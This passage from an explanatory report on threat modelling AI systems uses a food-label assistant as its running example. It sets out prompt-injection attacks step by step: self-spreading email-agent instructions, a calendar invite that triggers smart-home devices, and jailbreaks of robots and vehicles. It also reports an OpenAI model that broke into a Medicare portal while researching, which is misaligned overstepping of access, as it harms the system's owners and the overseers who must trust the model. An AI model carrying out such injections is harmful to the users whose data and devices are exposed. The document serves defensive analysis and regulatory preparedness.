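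Stolen information can help attackers reach a system even if it includes no credentials. Tom's Hardware describes a chain of events that began with LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting software to language models. Attackers used it to break into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The stolen data revealed how Anthropic names and stores its models, which helped an unauthorised group guess the online location of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. Even if Anthropic had replaced every credential that Mercor held, the group could still have used the naming pattern, which a company may not think to change after a breach.

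### Messages between agents

An instruction can also spread if an agent copies it into a message that another agent reads. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this in *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024) with e-mail assistants that look up old messages when drafting replies. They sent one assistant an e-mail with instructions to copy the same instructions into its reply. The recipient's assistant stored the reply, retrieved it later and passed the instructions on again, along with private data from its user's mailbox.

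The instructions keep spreading only if each assistant retrieves the planted message, copies the instructions accurately and sends its reply without anyone noticing. The experiment ran on the researchers' own test system, and well-documented outbreaks in real products are hard to find. It is easier to get an instruction to pass once, from one agent to another. In the Google project that Pillar tested, an agent with few privileges passed a planted instruction to one with many.

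The label assistant sends no messages to other agents, but the shared database could carry them. If another company's agent can write free text in the database, the label assistant will receive that text as input. Restricting entries to ingredient codes and yes-or-no answers would prevent this.

### A simple model of spread

Suppose each failed system exposes *k* others, and each exposed system fails with probability *p*. One failure then causes *R* further failures on average:

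*R* = *kp*

Each of those causes *R* more, so the next round adds *R*², the one after that *R*³, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the rounds shrink and the expected total, including the original failure, is:

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

The table shows the result when each failed system exposes eight others.

| Chance that an exposed system fails | *R* | Expected total of failed systems |
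|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 12% | 0.96 | 25 |
| 15% | 1.2 | No limit |

Raising the chance of spread from 10% to 12% multiplies the expected damage by five. At 15%, each round is on average larger than the one before, so the spread may keep growing. But if the outcomes are independent, a chain that starts from one system still dies out by luck about 65% of the time.

Modest controls can be worth having, because halving either *k* or *p* in the formula brings *R* down from 1.2 to 0.6 and the expected total to 2.5. A company can reduce *k* by giving each package its own publishing credential, so that a thief who steals one can't infect the rest. It can reduce *p* with the waiting periods and blocked install scripts that also help against malicious packages in general.

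The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- There are only so many systems, and many are connected to the same ones. Real spread slows as it runs out of new targets.
- Connections are very uneven. Most developers maintain nothing popular, while a few maintain packages that thousands of others install. An outbreak with a low average *R* can still become large if it reaches one of those few.
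- Defenders react. Registries remove infected packages and companies revoke credentials, so *R* falls over time, although a worm that publishes 20 versions in three seconds may finish several rounds first.
- Failures are often not independent. Eight companies might each have their own one-in-ten weakness, or they might all use one supplier whose software is weak one time in ten. *R* is 0.8 either way, but the companies that share a supplier will all fail together or not at all.

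Nobody appears to have measured *R* for Shai-Hulud or Miasma. The totals of infected packages aren't enough to calculate it, because they don't show how many packages the attackers infected by hand. The model is best used to compare designs, and an exact forecast from it would be misleading.

### When two checks make the same mistake

A company can try to lower *p* by adding another check. If two checks each miss 10% of errors and fail independently, together they miss 10% × 10%, or 1%. Whether or not the checks are independent, the chance that both miss an error is the chance that the first misses it multiplied by the chance that the second misses an error the first has missed.

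| When one check misses an error, how often the other misses it too | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 9% |

Two checks that use the same model may be close to the bottom row. They share the same training data, so a planted note that gets past one is likely to get past the other, and the manufacturer would pay for a second check that adds almost no protection.

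Using a different company's model is only a partial safeguard, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two wrong models choosing at random would agree only a third of the time. Errors were more similar among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models, even those from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes became more alike as models improved.

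These studies predate the leading models of late 2026. They also measure how often models agree when they are wrong, not how often one check misses what another has missed. The coding benchmark by Wu and colleagues gives a more recent indication. If its six models had succeeded independently at their individual rates, at least one would have written working and secure code in about 76% of the tasks. The actual figure was 44%. The models complemented one another, but far less than independence would predict, partly because some tasks were hard for all of them.

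People have the same problem. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote a program to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain, because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult.

The label team will therefore gain more from a different kind of check, such as the tick-box comparison or a laboratory test, than from a different brand of model.

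### From a planted instruction to a moving object

A wrong output can hurt someone when a machine acts on it. The best-known demonstration took place in an apartment where Google's assistant, Gemini, controlled the lights, the shutters and a boiler. Nassi, Cohen and Yair describe it in *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025):

1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
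2. The victim later asks Gemini what is on the calendar, and Gemini reads the title along with the other events.
3. The instructions tell Gemini to wait until the victim writes something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then operate a device in the home.
4. The victim says thanks, and the shutters open or the boiler comes on.

Because of the delay in the third step, checks that look for a dangerous action immediately after the model reads outside text can miss one that follows the user's next message. An approval rule tied to the action itself would catch it whenever it came. The researchers reported the attack to Google in February 2025, and Google added confirmations for sensitive actions and improved its detection of injected instructions. Google knew of no real attacks of this kind.

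Other researchers have attacked robots and vehicles. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues used an automated method to find wordings that made a driving simulator, a wheeled research robot and a commercial robot dog accept harmful tasks. The method often succeeded on every task. The attacker in these tests was the person giving the robot orders. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues showed that an outsider could do something similar with a printed sign. The signs carried short commands, which the vehicle's vision-language model read through its camera and followed. The attack worked in about 82% of tests on one driving system, and the team also tried it on a small real vehicle.

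The sign attack is an indirect prompt injection that reaches the model through its view of the street. A team can't remove this input, because reading signs is part of driving.

A chatbot that controls no machinery can also cause physical harm through the people who act on its advice. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) traced how an attack on a hospital's AI assistant could lead to unsafe treatment. They split each path into what must already have gone wrong, the attack itself and the final harm. For instance, an attacker might take over a clinician's session and then use it to feed the model false instructions. Many paths passed through the same few points, such as the login and the software that coordinates the tools, so one good control at such a point could interrupt several attacks. Nagaraja and Bahsi did a structured analysis of a typical design and did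 not test a working hospital system.

Their method suits the label assistant. The false "no" for sesame has already happened, the missing warning comes next, and the harm is an allergic reaction. Injected notes, a poisoned database entry and flawed code can all lead to that reaction, and in each case the error passes through the approved label.

### Recorded injuries

Well-documented injuries from prompt injection are hard to find, but ordinary IT failures have harmed patients. In June 2024, criminals encrypted the systems of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London, and demanded a ransom. The two most affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. The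 trust's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result.

The hospitals had not been broken into themselves. They shared a supplier, and that was enough.

*Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimates that ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the government insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. The researchers compared patients who were already in hospital when an attack began with similar patients at other times. The estimate depends on how well these groups match, but it fits what one would expect when hospitals lose access to records and test results.

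AI has also injured people without any attacker. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the taxi pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about six metres. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars because each would have made the same mistake.

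| Case | Attacker | AI | Recorded injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitations (2025) | Researchers | Yes | None |
| Robots given harmful tasks (2024) | Researchers | Yes | None |
| Signs that hijack vehicles (2025) | Researchers | Yes | None |
| Synnovis (2024) | Criminals | No | One death, with delay as a contributing factor |
| Cruise taxi (2023) | None | Yes | Serious injury |
| "Dairy-free" yoghurt (2017) | None | No | One death |

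Each step in the chain has therefore happened somewhere. Attackers have hijacked models that control devices, attacks on IT have hurt patients, and AI in control of a machine has hurt a bystander. None of these cases involved all three steps. That may change as companies connect more models to equipment, though the table gives no evidence of how soon or how often.

### Interlocks, staged release and manual fallback

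An interlock is a device that prevents a dangerous action even if the software commands it. A microwave oven, for example, has switches that cut the power when the door opens. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, relied on software for several protections that an earlier model had provided with physical interlocks. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Leveson and Turner reported in 1993 that the earlier machine's software had a similar fault, but its interlocks had blown fuses and kept patients safe.

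*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which American and Australian security agencies published with partners in several other countries, says that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions for industrial equipment in factories and utilities. It recommends that operators keep people responsible for those decisions and make sure that the plant can fail safely or carry on without the AI.

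In the Gemini apartment, a simple thermostat on the boiler would limit the water temperature no matter who had switched the boiler on. Labels are harder to protect this way. A barcode reader on the packaging line can stop the machine if a pack carries the label for a different recipe, a common and dangerous mistake, but it can't detect a false statement on the label for the right recipe.

Staged release limits how many people a new fault can reach. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. If it had sent the update to 1% of those machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped the release. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for this type of update.

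The method works well for faults that appear quickly. The CrowdStrike fault crashed machines within minutes, but an AI product may fail only on rare inputs. If a new version of the label assistant omits an allergen from 1 label in 1,000, a trial on 100 labels has about a 10% chance of including at least one such error, and someone would still have to notice it. The team should therefore start with a small product range and also test the new version on old recipes whose correct labels it knows, particularly those with unusual ingredients. It should keep the previous version ready so that it can switch back within minutes.

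Manual fallback means being able to continue without the system. During the Synnovis attack, hospitals went back to handling blood tests largely by hand, which saved lives, but they could process far fewer tests than normal. Because they could not match patients' blood at the usual speed, they used more type O, which is safe for most people. This used up a scarce supply, and the health service appealed for donors.

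If the assistant drafts 200 labels a day and the staff can write 20 by hand, the company needs to decide in advance which products come first when the assistant is unavailable. The staff also need practice, because people who only approve drafts may forget how to prepare a label from the original records. Running the label office without the assistant for one day every few months would show whether they still know how.

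The team also has to choose what the system does in the minutes before anyone takes over. Pulling over was the wrong choice for Cruise's car with a pedestrian underneath it, though it must have seemed sensible to the engineers. For the label assistant, the obvious choice is to keep printing the last approved label. That is safe only if the factory keeps making the old recipe, so a recipe change has to wait until its new label is ready.

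## Legal and regulatory consequences

A recipe change can wait until its label is ready, but a wrong label already in the shops can have legal consequences within hours. Suppose a supplier's planted note makes the label assistant leave out a sesame warning, and a shopper in the European Union ends up in hospital. The note also made the page where the employee reviews drafts leak the names and e-mail addresses of people at other suppliers. By now the manufacturer also sells the assistant to other food companies, which install it on their own computers. If the manufacturer discovers all this at 9 a.m. on a Monday, it faces these deadlines:

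1. At once, it has to withdraw the product, tell the food authority, and warn and recall from customers who may have bought it.
2. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday, it owes the cybersecurity authorities an early warning about the software it sells, and probably another about the attack on its own systems.
3. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, it owes fuller versions of both, and a separate report to the data-protection authority.
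4. Within about a month, it has to send final reports to the cybersecurity authorities.
5. For about three years, the shopper can sue.

Each recipient needs different facts. The food authority will ask for batch numbers, and the data-protection authority will ask for an estimate of how many people the leak affected. The team can answer by Thursday only if it was already keeping the right records.

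### Who has to report, and when

The table shows the main EU duties as of December 2026. Where a fine has two limits, the higher one normally applies.

| Law | Who must act | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Food Law | Food companies | Reason to believe that food is unsafe | Immediately | Each country decides |
| GDPR, the EU's privacy law | Whoever decides how to use the personal data | A breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
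| NIS 2, on security in important sectors | Most food producers with 50 or more staff, among others | A significant security incident | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month | At least €7 million or 1.4% for food producers |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | 24 hours, 72 hours and a final report | €15 million or 2.5% |
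| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the widest incidents | Mostly left to each country |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | None, because the security duty is continuous | From December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| Product Liability Directive | Makers of products and components | A defect that injures someone | No report | No fine, but compensation |

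A privacy breach that also violates the GDPR's basic principles can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for reporting breaches to regulators from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

Some of these duties depend on how the failure happened. If the supplier had simply ticked "no" for sesame, the recall and the injury claim would be the same. But nobody would have manipulated the software and no personal data would have leaked, so the other reports would probably not be required.

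### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other rules apply from 11 December 2027. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on a severe incident is due one month after the 72-hour notification. The product's maker must also tell affected users how to protect themselves.

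The planted note may not count as an actively exploited vulnerability. According to Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, that requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor used the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. The supplier had permission to write in the box, but not to give the model orders. The "severe incident" trigger probably fits better, because it includes anything that could damage a product's ability to protect the integrity of important data. A company that is unsure has good reason to report, since under the act a notification does not in itself increase liability.

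The manufacturer must file this report only because it sells the assistant. The act would not cover a tool that it kept for its own use, because that tool would not be on the market. Software that customers reach only over the internet is also usually outside the act, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of guidance the Commission published in July. However, the reporting duties cover products sold before the act applied, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that they continue after the maker stops supporting a product. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they can be fined for missing the later ones.

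### The AI Act and its postponed dates

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which the act defines through two lists. One covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The other covers sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, so the recruiter's CV-scoring model would be high-risk. Food labelling is on neither list, so the act has little bearing on the label assistant, even though a wrong label can kill someone.

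For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out a duty to resist attempts by outsiders to change how a system behaves. It lists data poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and tampering with pre-trained components. The general duty is wide enough to include prompt injection, though it isn't listed by name.

This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

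Article 73, which requires serious incidents to be reported, was not postponed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so the reporting duty will probably apply to few systems before December 2027. A company that already sells such a system should get legal advice before relying on this reading.

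Once the duty takes effect, it will cover deaths, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights. The normal reporting limit is 15 days from when the provider or the user becomes aware, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The two-day limit applies to widespread infringements and to serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission's draft guidance would limit AI Act reporting to violations of fundamental rights for companies that already report under a law such as NIS 2, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

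Article 73 also bars a provider from changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes before it has told the authorities. A team that rushes out a fix could therefore break the law by destroying evidence. It can avoid this by saving the model version, the prompts and the retrieved records before changing anything. The label team should do the same, even though the article doesn't bind it.

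artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* lists the duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Article 73 is not among them, so countries set their own penalties for breaching it. Where the Commission's AI Office supervises a system directly, it can fine a company for breaking any applicable provision. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies.

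### Product liability for software

An injured person normally has to prove that a company was careless. Under product liability, they have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not carelessness. EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, extends product liability to software. A chart by the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2024) shows that the directive covers stand-alone programs, software that runs as an online service, and AI systems. It excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

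Several of its rules matter for threat modelling:

- A product can be defective because it lacks the security that people are entitled to expect.
- The company's liability to the victim does not shrink because an attacker also contributed to the harm.
- A court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.
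- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

The company can rebut these presumptions, but breaking a security rule could still expose it to both a fine and an injury claim that is easier for the claimant to win.

The new rules apply to products put into circulation after 8 December 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, 2026), and older products stay under the 1985 directive. But a directive works through national laws, and many countries are late. When the law firm Reed Smith surveyed them, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve others had drafts. Austria published its draft on 23 October (Wolf Theiss, *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, 2026). For a while, victims of the same faulty program may have different rights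 in different countries.

The shopper with the sesame allergy can claim against the manufacturer without relying on the software rules. Food has long been a product under these laws, and a biscuit without its allergen warning is defective. The shopper doesn't need to know that a language model wrote the label.

### Who pays when the cause lies upstream

The manufacturer will probably pay first and then try to recover the money from whoever caused the failure. Its chances of recovering the money depend on where the fault began.

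| Origin of the fault | Can the shopper claim there directly? | Can the manufacturer recover its costs? |
|---|---|---|
| An ingredient supplier hid the sesame | Yes, as the maker of a defective component | Usually, if the supplier can afford it |
| A software company sold a faulty assistant | Perhaps, as the maker of defective software | As far as the contract allows |
| The language model ignored a warning | Untested in court | Usually only up to a cap in the contract |
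| A volunteer's free package contained a flaw | Not under the directive | Hardly ever, since open-source licences exclude liability |
| The manufacturer's own staff misconfigured the assistant | The claim stays with the manufacturer | Only from insurance |

A liability cap in a supplier's contract can matter more than who was at fault. Suppose the recall and the injury claim cost €500,000, and the contract limits the model supplier's liability to the past year's fees of €20,000. Even if the manufacturer proves that the model caused the harm, it still bears €480,000. A threat model that lists a risk as transferred to a supplier should therefore record how much of the loss the contract transfers.

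EU law also puts most of the responsibility for free packages on the company that sells the finished product. Orrick explains that, under the Commission's guidance, the company is not responsible for each package's own compliance, but it must check the packages with due care and its whole product must comply. People who contribute code without controlling releases have no such duties. This seems fair, because volunteers can't know how others will use their code. If a coding agent installs 40 packages in an afternoon, however, the company must check all of them.

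Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an importer or distributor that sells software under its own name takes on the manufacturer's duties, and so does a company that substantially modifies a product and sells it on. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. It also requires suppliers of components for these systems to give the provider the information it needs, and the 2026 amendments added fines for failing to do so.

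Courts have decided few cases about AI products. The best known is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

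The case is a clear warning to companies that plan to blame their AI, but it is a weak precedent. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, nobody had attacked the chatbot, and the tribunal did not consider whether the chatbot's supplier should pay.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which hackers had stolen data about millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a break-in doesn't in itself prove that security was inadequate. But the agency had to prove that its precautions were appropriate, and it could not avoid paying compensation just because criminals had caused the leak. A dated threat model, with evidence that the team built the controls it chose, could help a company in this position.

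American law is also unsettled on whether AI is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a teenager's death proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but the parties settled before trial. No court appears to have decided who is liable for harm caused by an indirect prompt injection, a poisoned model or a hallucinated package.

### Rules for makers of the largest models

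Some of the most discussed AI laws don't apply to ordinary product companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue face stricter rules, including a requirement to publish safety frameworks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

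The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold and a 72-hour deadline. Fines for a first violation also reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028. In the EU, makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

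A company that builds on one of these models has no duties under the three state laws. It can still use the published frameworks and audits when choosing a supplier, but these deal mainly with catastrophic risks and won't show whether a model overlooks an allergen such as sesame.

### The Medicare portal breach

A late report can do more political damage than the incident itself. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia when it came to a public portal with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The model found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the portal's public interface without a password. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives the timeline, drawing on The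 Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gets into the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing earlier training and tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff read the e-mail |
| 15 September | The agency tells Australia's cybersecurity authorities |
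| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI and the Australian government both report no evidence that the model reached patients' records. OpenAI mentions only aggregate statistics and internal file names. The government says the model opened non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese alleged that it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Three other government systems were also involved.

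Prime Minister Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. Ministers released the five-paragraph e-mail to the press. OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. By November, Information Age was reporting that the government planned a crackdown on AI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the government's own delays through officials' e-mails and texts.

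A 72-hour deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Of the 84 days between the breach and the e-mail, about eight weeks passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, and reporting deadlines normally start when a company becomes aware. Better monitoring would therefore have saved more time than a stricter deadline. OpenAI chose to spend the remaining four weeks finishing its investigation before sending the e-mail, which is the kind of delay early-warning rules are meant to prevent.

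The laws described above probably would not have required OpenAI to warn the agency if the same thing had happened in Europe, either. The Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to report flaws in their own products, and the GDPR requires them to report leaks of personal data they control. Here the flaw was in somebody else's server, and no personal data is known to have leaked. SB 53 mostly defines critical incidents by death, injury or catastrophic risk. These laws therefore leave a gap when an agent breaks into someone else's system without hurting anyone.

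To prepare for both sides of such a case, the label team needs a list of security contacts at its suppliers, its retailers and the shared allergen database, and a published contact address that reaches someone who can act that day.

### Better threat models or more paperwork

Supporters of these duties can point to the gaps that voluntary practice left. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies used to disclose vulnerabilities mainly through voluntary sharing. A team that must report within 24 hours has to know beforehand which products contain a component and who uses them, so it has a practical reason to keep component lists up to date.

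The law also changes how a team may respond to a threat. Orrick notes that the Cyber Resilience Act requires a maker to judge its risks against a legal standard, not its own tolerance or budget. If available measures can't reduce a risk far enough, the maker may have to change the product's design or purpose instead of simply accepting the risk. The reports could eventually help everyone else, because the EU's cybersecurity agency has to publish an analysis of trends every two years. Threat modellers badly need such figures, since most of what they know about attacks on AI comes from researchers' demonstrations.

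The EU itself has given critics support, acknowledging in the regulation that postponed the high-risk rules that late standards and late national authorities made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". Companies were producing documents before anyone could tell them what a good one looked like. Many others weren't preparing at all. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), from a company that sells vulnerability scanners, cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act. Business groups also complain that the new liability presumptions are unclear and could increase litigation, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

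A more serious objection is that the rules can discourage companies from looking for problems. The duty to report depends on what a maker knows, and Addleshaw Goddard points out that the act doesn't require makers to search their old products for flaws. A company can therefore avoid reporting deadlines by not looking. A threat model that lists an unfixed weakness may also end up as evidence in court, so lawyers might advise engineers to write less down, which would defeat the purpose of threat modelling.

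The liability rules partly correct this, because a company without records will struggle to show that its precautions were appropriate. It is too early to tell which incentive is stronger, because the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties are less than three months old, courts have issued no judgments under the new liability rules, and nobody appears to have measured whether regulated companies find more threats. The paperwork objection seems stronger against laws that require documents nobody uses than against laws that require prompt reports of attacks other companies could still stop.

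The label team can reduce its reporting work by maintaining one threat model and basing every report on it. For each threat, the team can list who must be told, by when, and which record would supply the facts. It should also rehearse once with an invented Monday-morning incident, preferably while the person who usually handles incidents is away.

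## Ranking the threats, with a worked threat model

A team can use a single threat model for every report it has to make only if the model includes the right threats. A small team also has to decide which to deal with first. Identifying and ranking the threats both involve more guesswork than a finished table of risks shows.

### Ways of finding threats

Many teams start by adapting STRIDE. They still go through the data flow diagram element by element, but they also check for AI-specific threats, such as poisoned training data under "tampering". This method covers everything on the diagram evenly but misses threats to any part of the system left off it.

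An asset-first method starts from what is worth protecting. Microsoft recommends this for AI systems and counts users' safety and their trust in the output as assets. It warns that teams often under-protect such abstract assets, although failures to protect them do the most lasting damage. The label assistant's most important asset is a correct allergen statement, which has no box of its own on the diagram.

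Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure. They sort the assets of an AI system into eight types, including inputs, outputs, datasets and model parameters. They define nine capabilities an attacker might gain over an asset, from noticing when the system uses it to changing it at will. For each weakness, the analyst records which asset it affects and what capability it gives, then follows the effects from one asset to the next. For example, a supplier can add text to the label assistant's input and so influence the draft, which depends on that input. Approved entries go into the shared database, so the supplier can also influence what other companies' systems read. The analyst traces these effects once and can reuse the results when a new attack appears.

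The method also helps with components the team can't inspect. For example, the team could write down its assumption that the model's developer screens training data, then work out which assets would be harmed if the assumption were false.

Catalogues start from attacks. ATLAS, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, breaks attacks on AI into steps and lists common techniques for each. With MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's seven-layer scheme, the analyst looks for threats in each layer. OWASP publishes short lists of the biggest risks. A catalogue can suggest attacks a team would never have thought of, and it gives attacks names that other people recognise. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that ATLAS makes defenders re-examine the product for each attack, but they still regard such catalogues as a complement to their own method.

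OWASP now has separate top-ten lists for language-model applications and for agents. The first treats the model as a component, and the second covers models that use tools, keep memory and set off further actions. The label assistant's model partly fits both descriptions, so its team should check both lists.

A small team could first name the assets, then go through the diagram, and finally use a catalogue to look for gaps.

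### Three methods tried on one system

Few researchers have compared these methods on a real product. In July 2026, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues reported applying three of them to the company system that reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports. They had screened 337 papers, found eight that described suitable methods, and picked three designed for generative AI:

- AIaaS, which adapts STRIDE and groups threats by asset;
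- ADMIn, which looks for attacks on datasets, models and inputs;
- ThreatFinderAI, a software tool that adds assets such as prompts to the diagram and takes threats from ATLAS and OWASP material.

They then checked the results against OWASP's 2025 top ten.

| Threat on the 2025 list | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
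| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption (running up computing costs) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |

The tenth category, weaknesses in similarity search, did not apply to this system. AIaaS has no category for data poisoning, so the researchers covered it under STRIDE's "tampering".

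The gaps are serious because a team using any of these methods alone might have had no entry for supply-chain threats or excessive agency. A malicious package is an example of the first. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database is an example of the second, because it had far more access than its job required.

This is partly because the researchers examined only the processes that used a language model and the data flowing in and out of them. A diagram of a running system doesn't show the earlier step of a developer installing a package. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also found that none of the methods had symbols or threat lists for outside libraries. A team can partly fix this by adding the package registry and the developers' machines to its diagram.

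Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven questions, including the one about effort. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have caught data leaks through cloud services on its own. The developers wanted templates, a short training session, a link to their work-tracking software, and clear ownership of each task.

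The study covered one system at one company, and the developers had only read a report on the methods, so their ratings of effort are impressions. The researchers decided which threats matched each OWASP category and left out doubtful matches, so a few of the "No" entries may understate what a method covers. All three methods date from 2024. Coverage is also a weak measure of quality, because a vague threat counts as much as a precise one. The study is good evidence that published methods can miss whole classes of threat, but it offers little help in choosing between them.

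### Attack trees and scores

A list of threats doesn't show how they combine. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) argue that entries on such lists are usually too vague to score. They used STRIDE, ATLAS and an OWASP list to find threats to a hospital assistant, then arranged those threats in attack trees.

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. At an AND node every step must succeed, while at an OR node one is enough. For the label assistant, the goal could be "a product goes on sale without an allergen warning it needs". A supplier's note, a malicious package or a corrupted database could each cause this, so they meet at an OR node. The note works only if a supplier is hostile, the model follows the note's instructions and the employee doesn't notice the missing warning, so those steps meet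 at an AND node.

If the chances are independent, an analyst multiplies them at an AND node. At an OR node with branches of probability *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)

The tree also shows where a defence would help most. Blocking any one step under an AND node closes that route, but an OR node stays open until the team has blocked every branch.

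Nagaraja and Bahsi score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact, then multiply the two scores. They base the likelihood score on the most plausible route alone. This is quick, but it understates risks with several routes, since three independent routes with a 1% chance each give a combined chance of about 3%.

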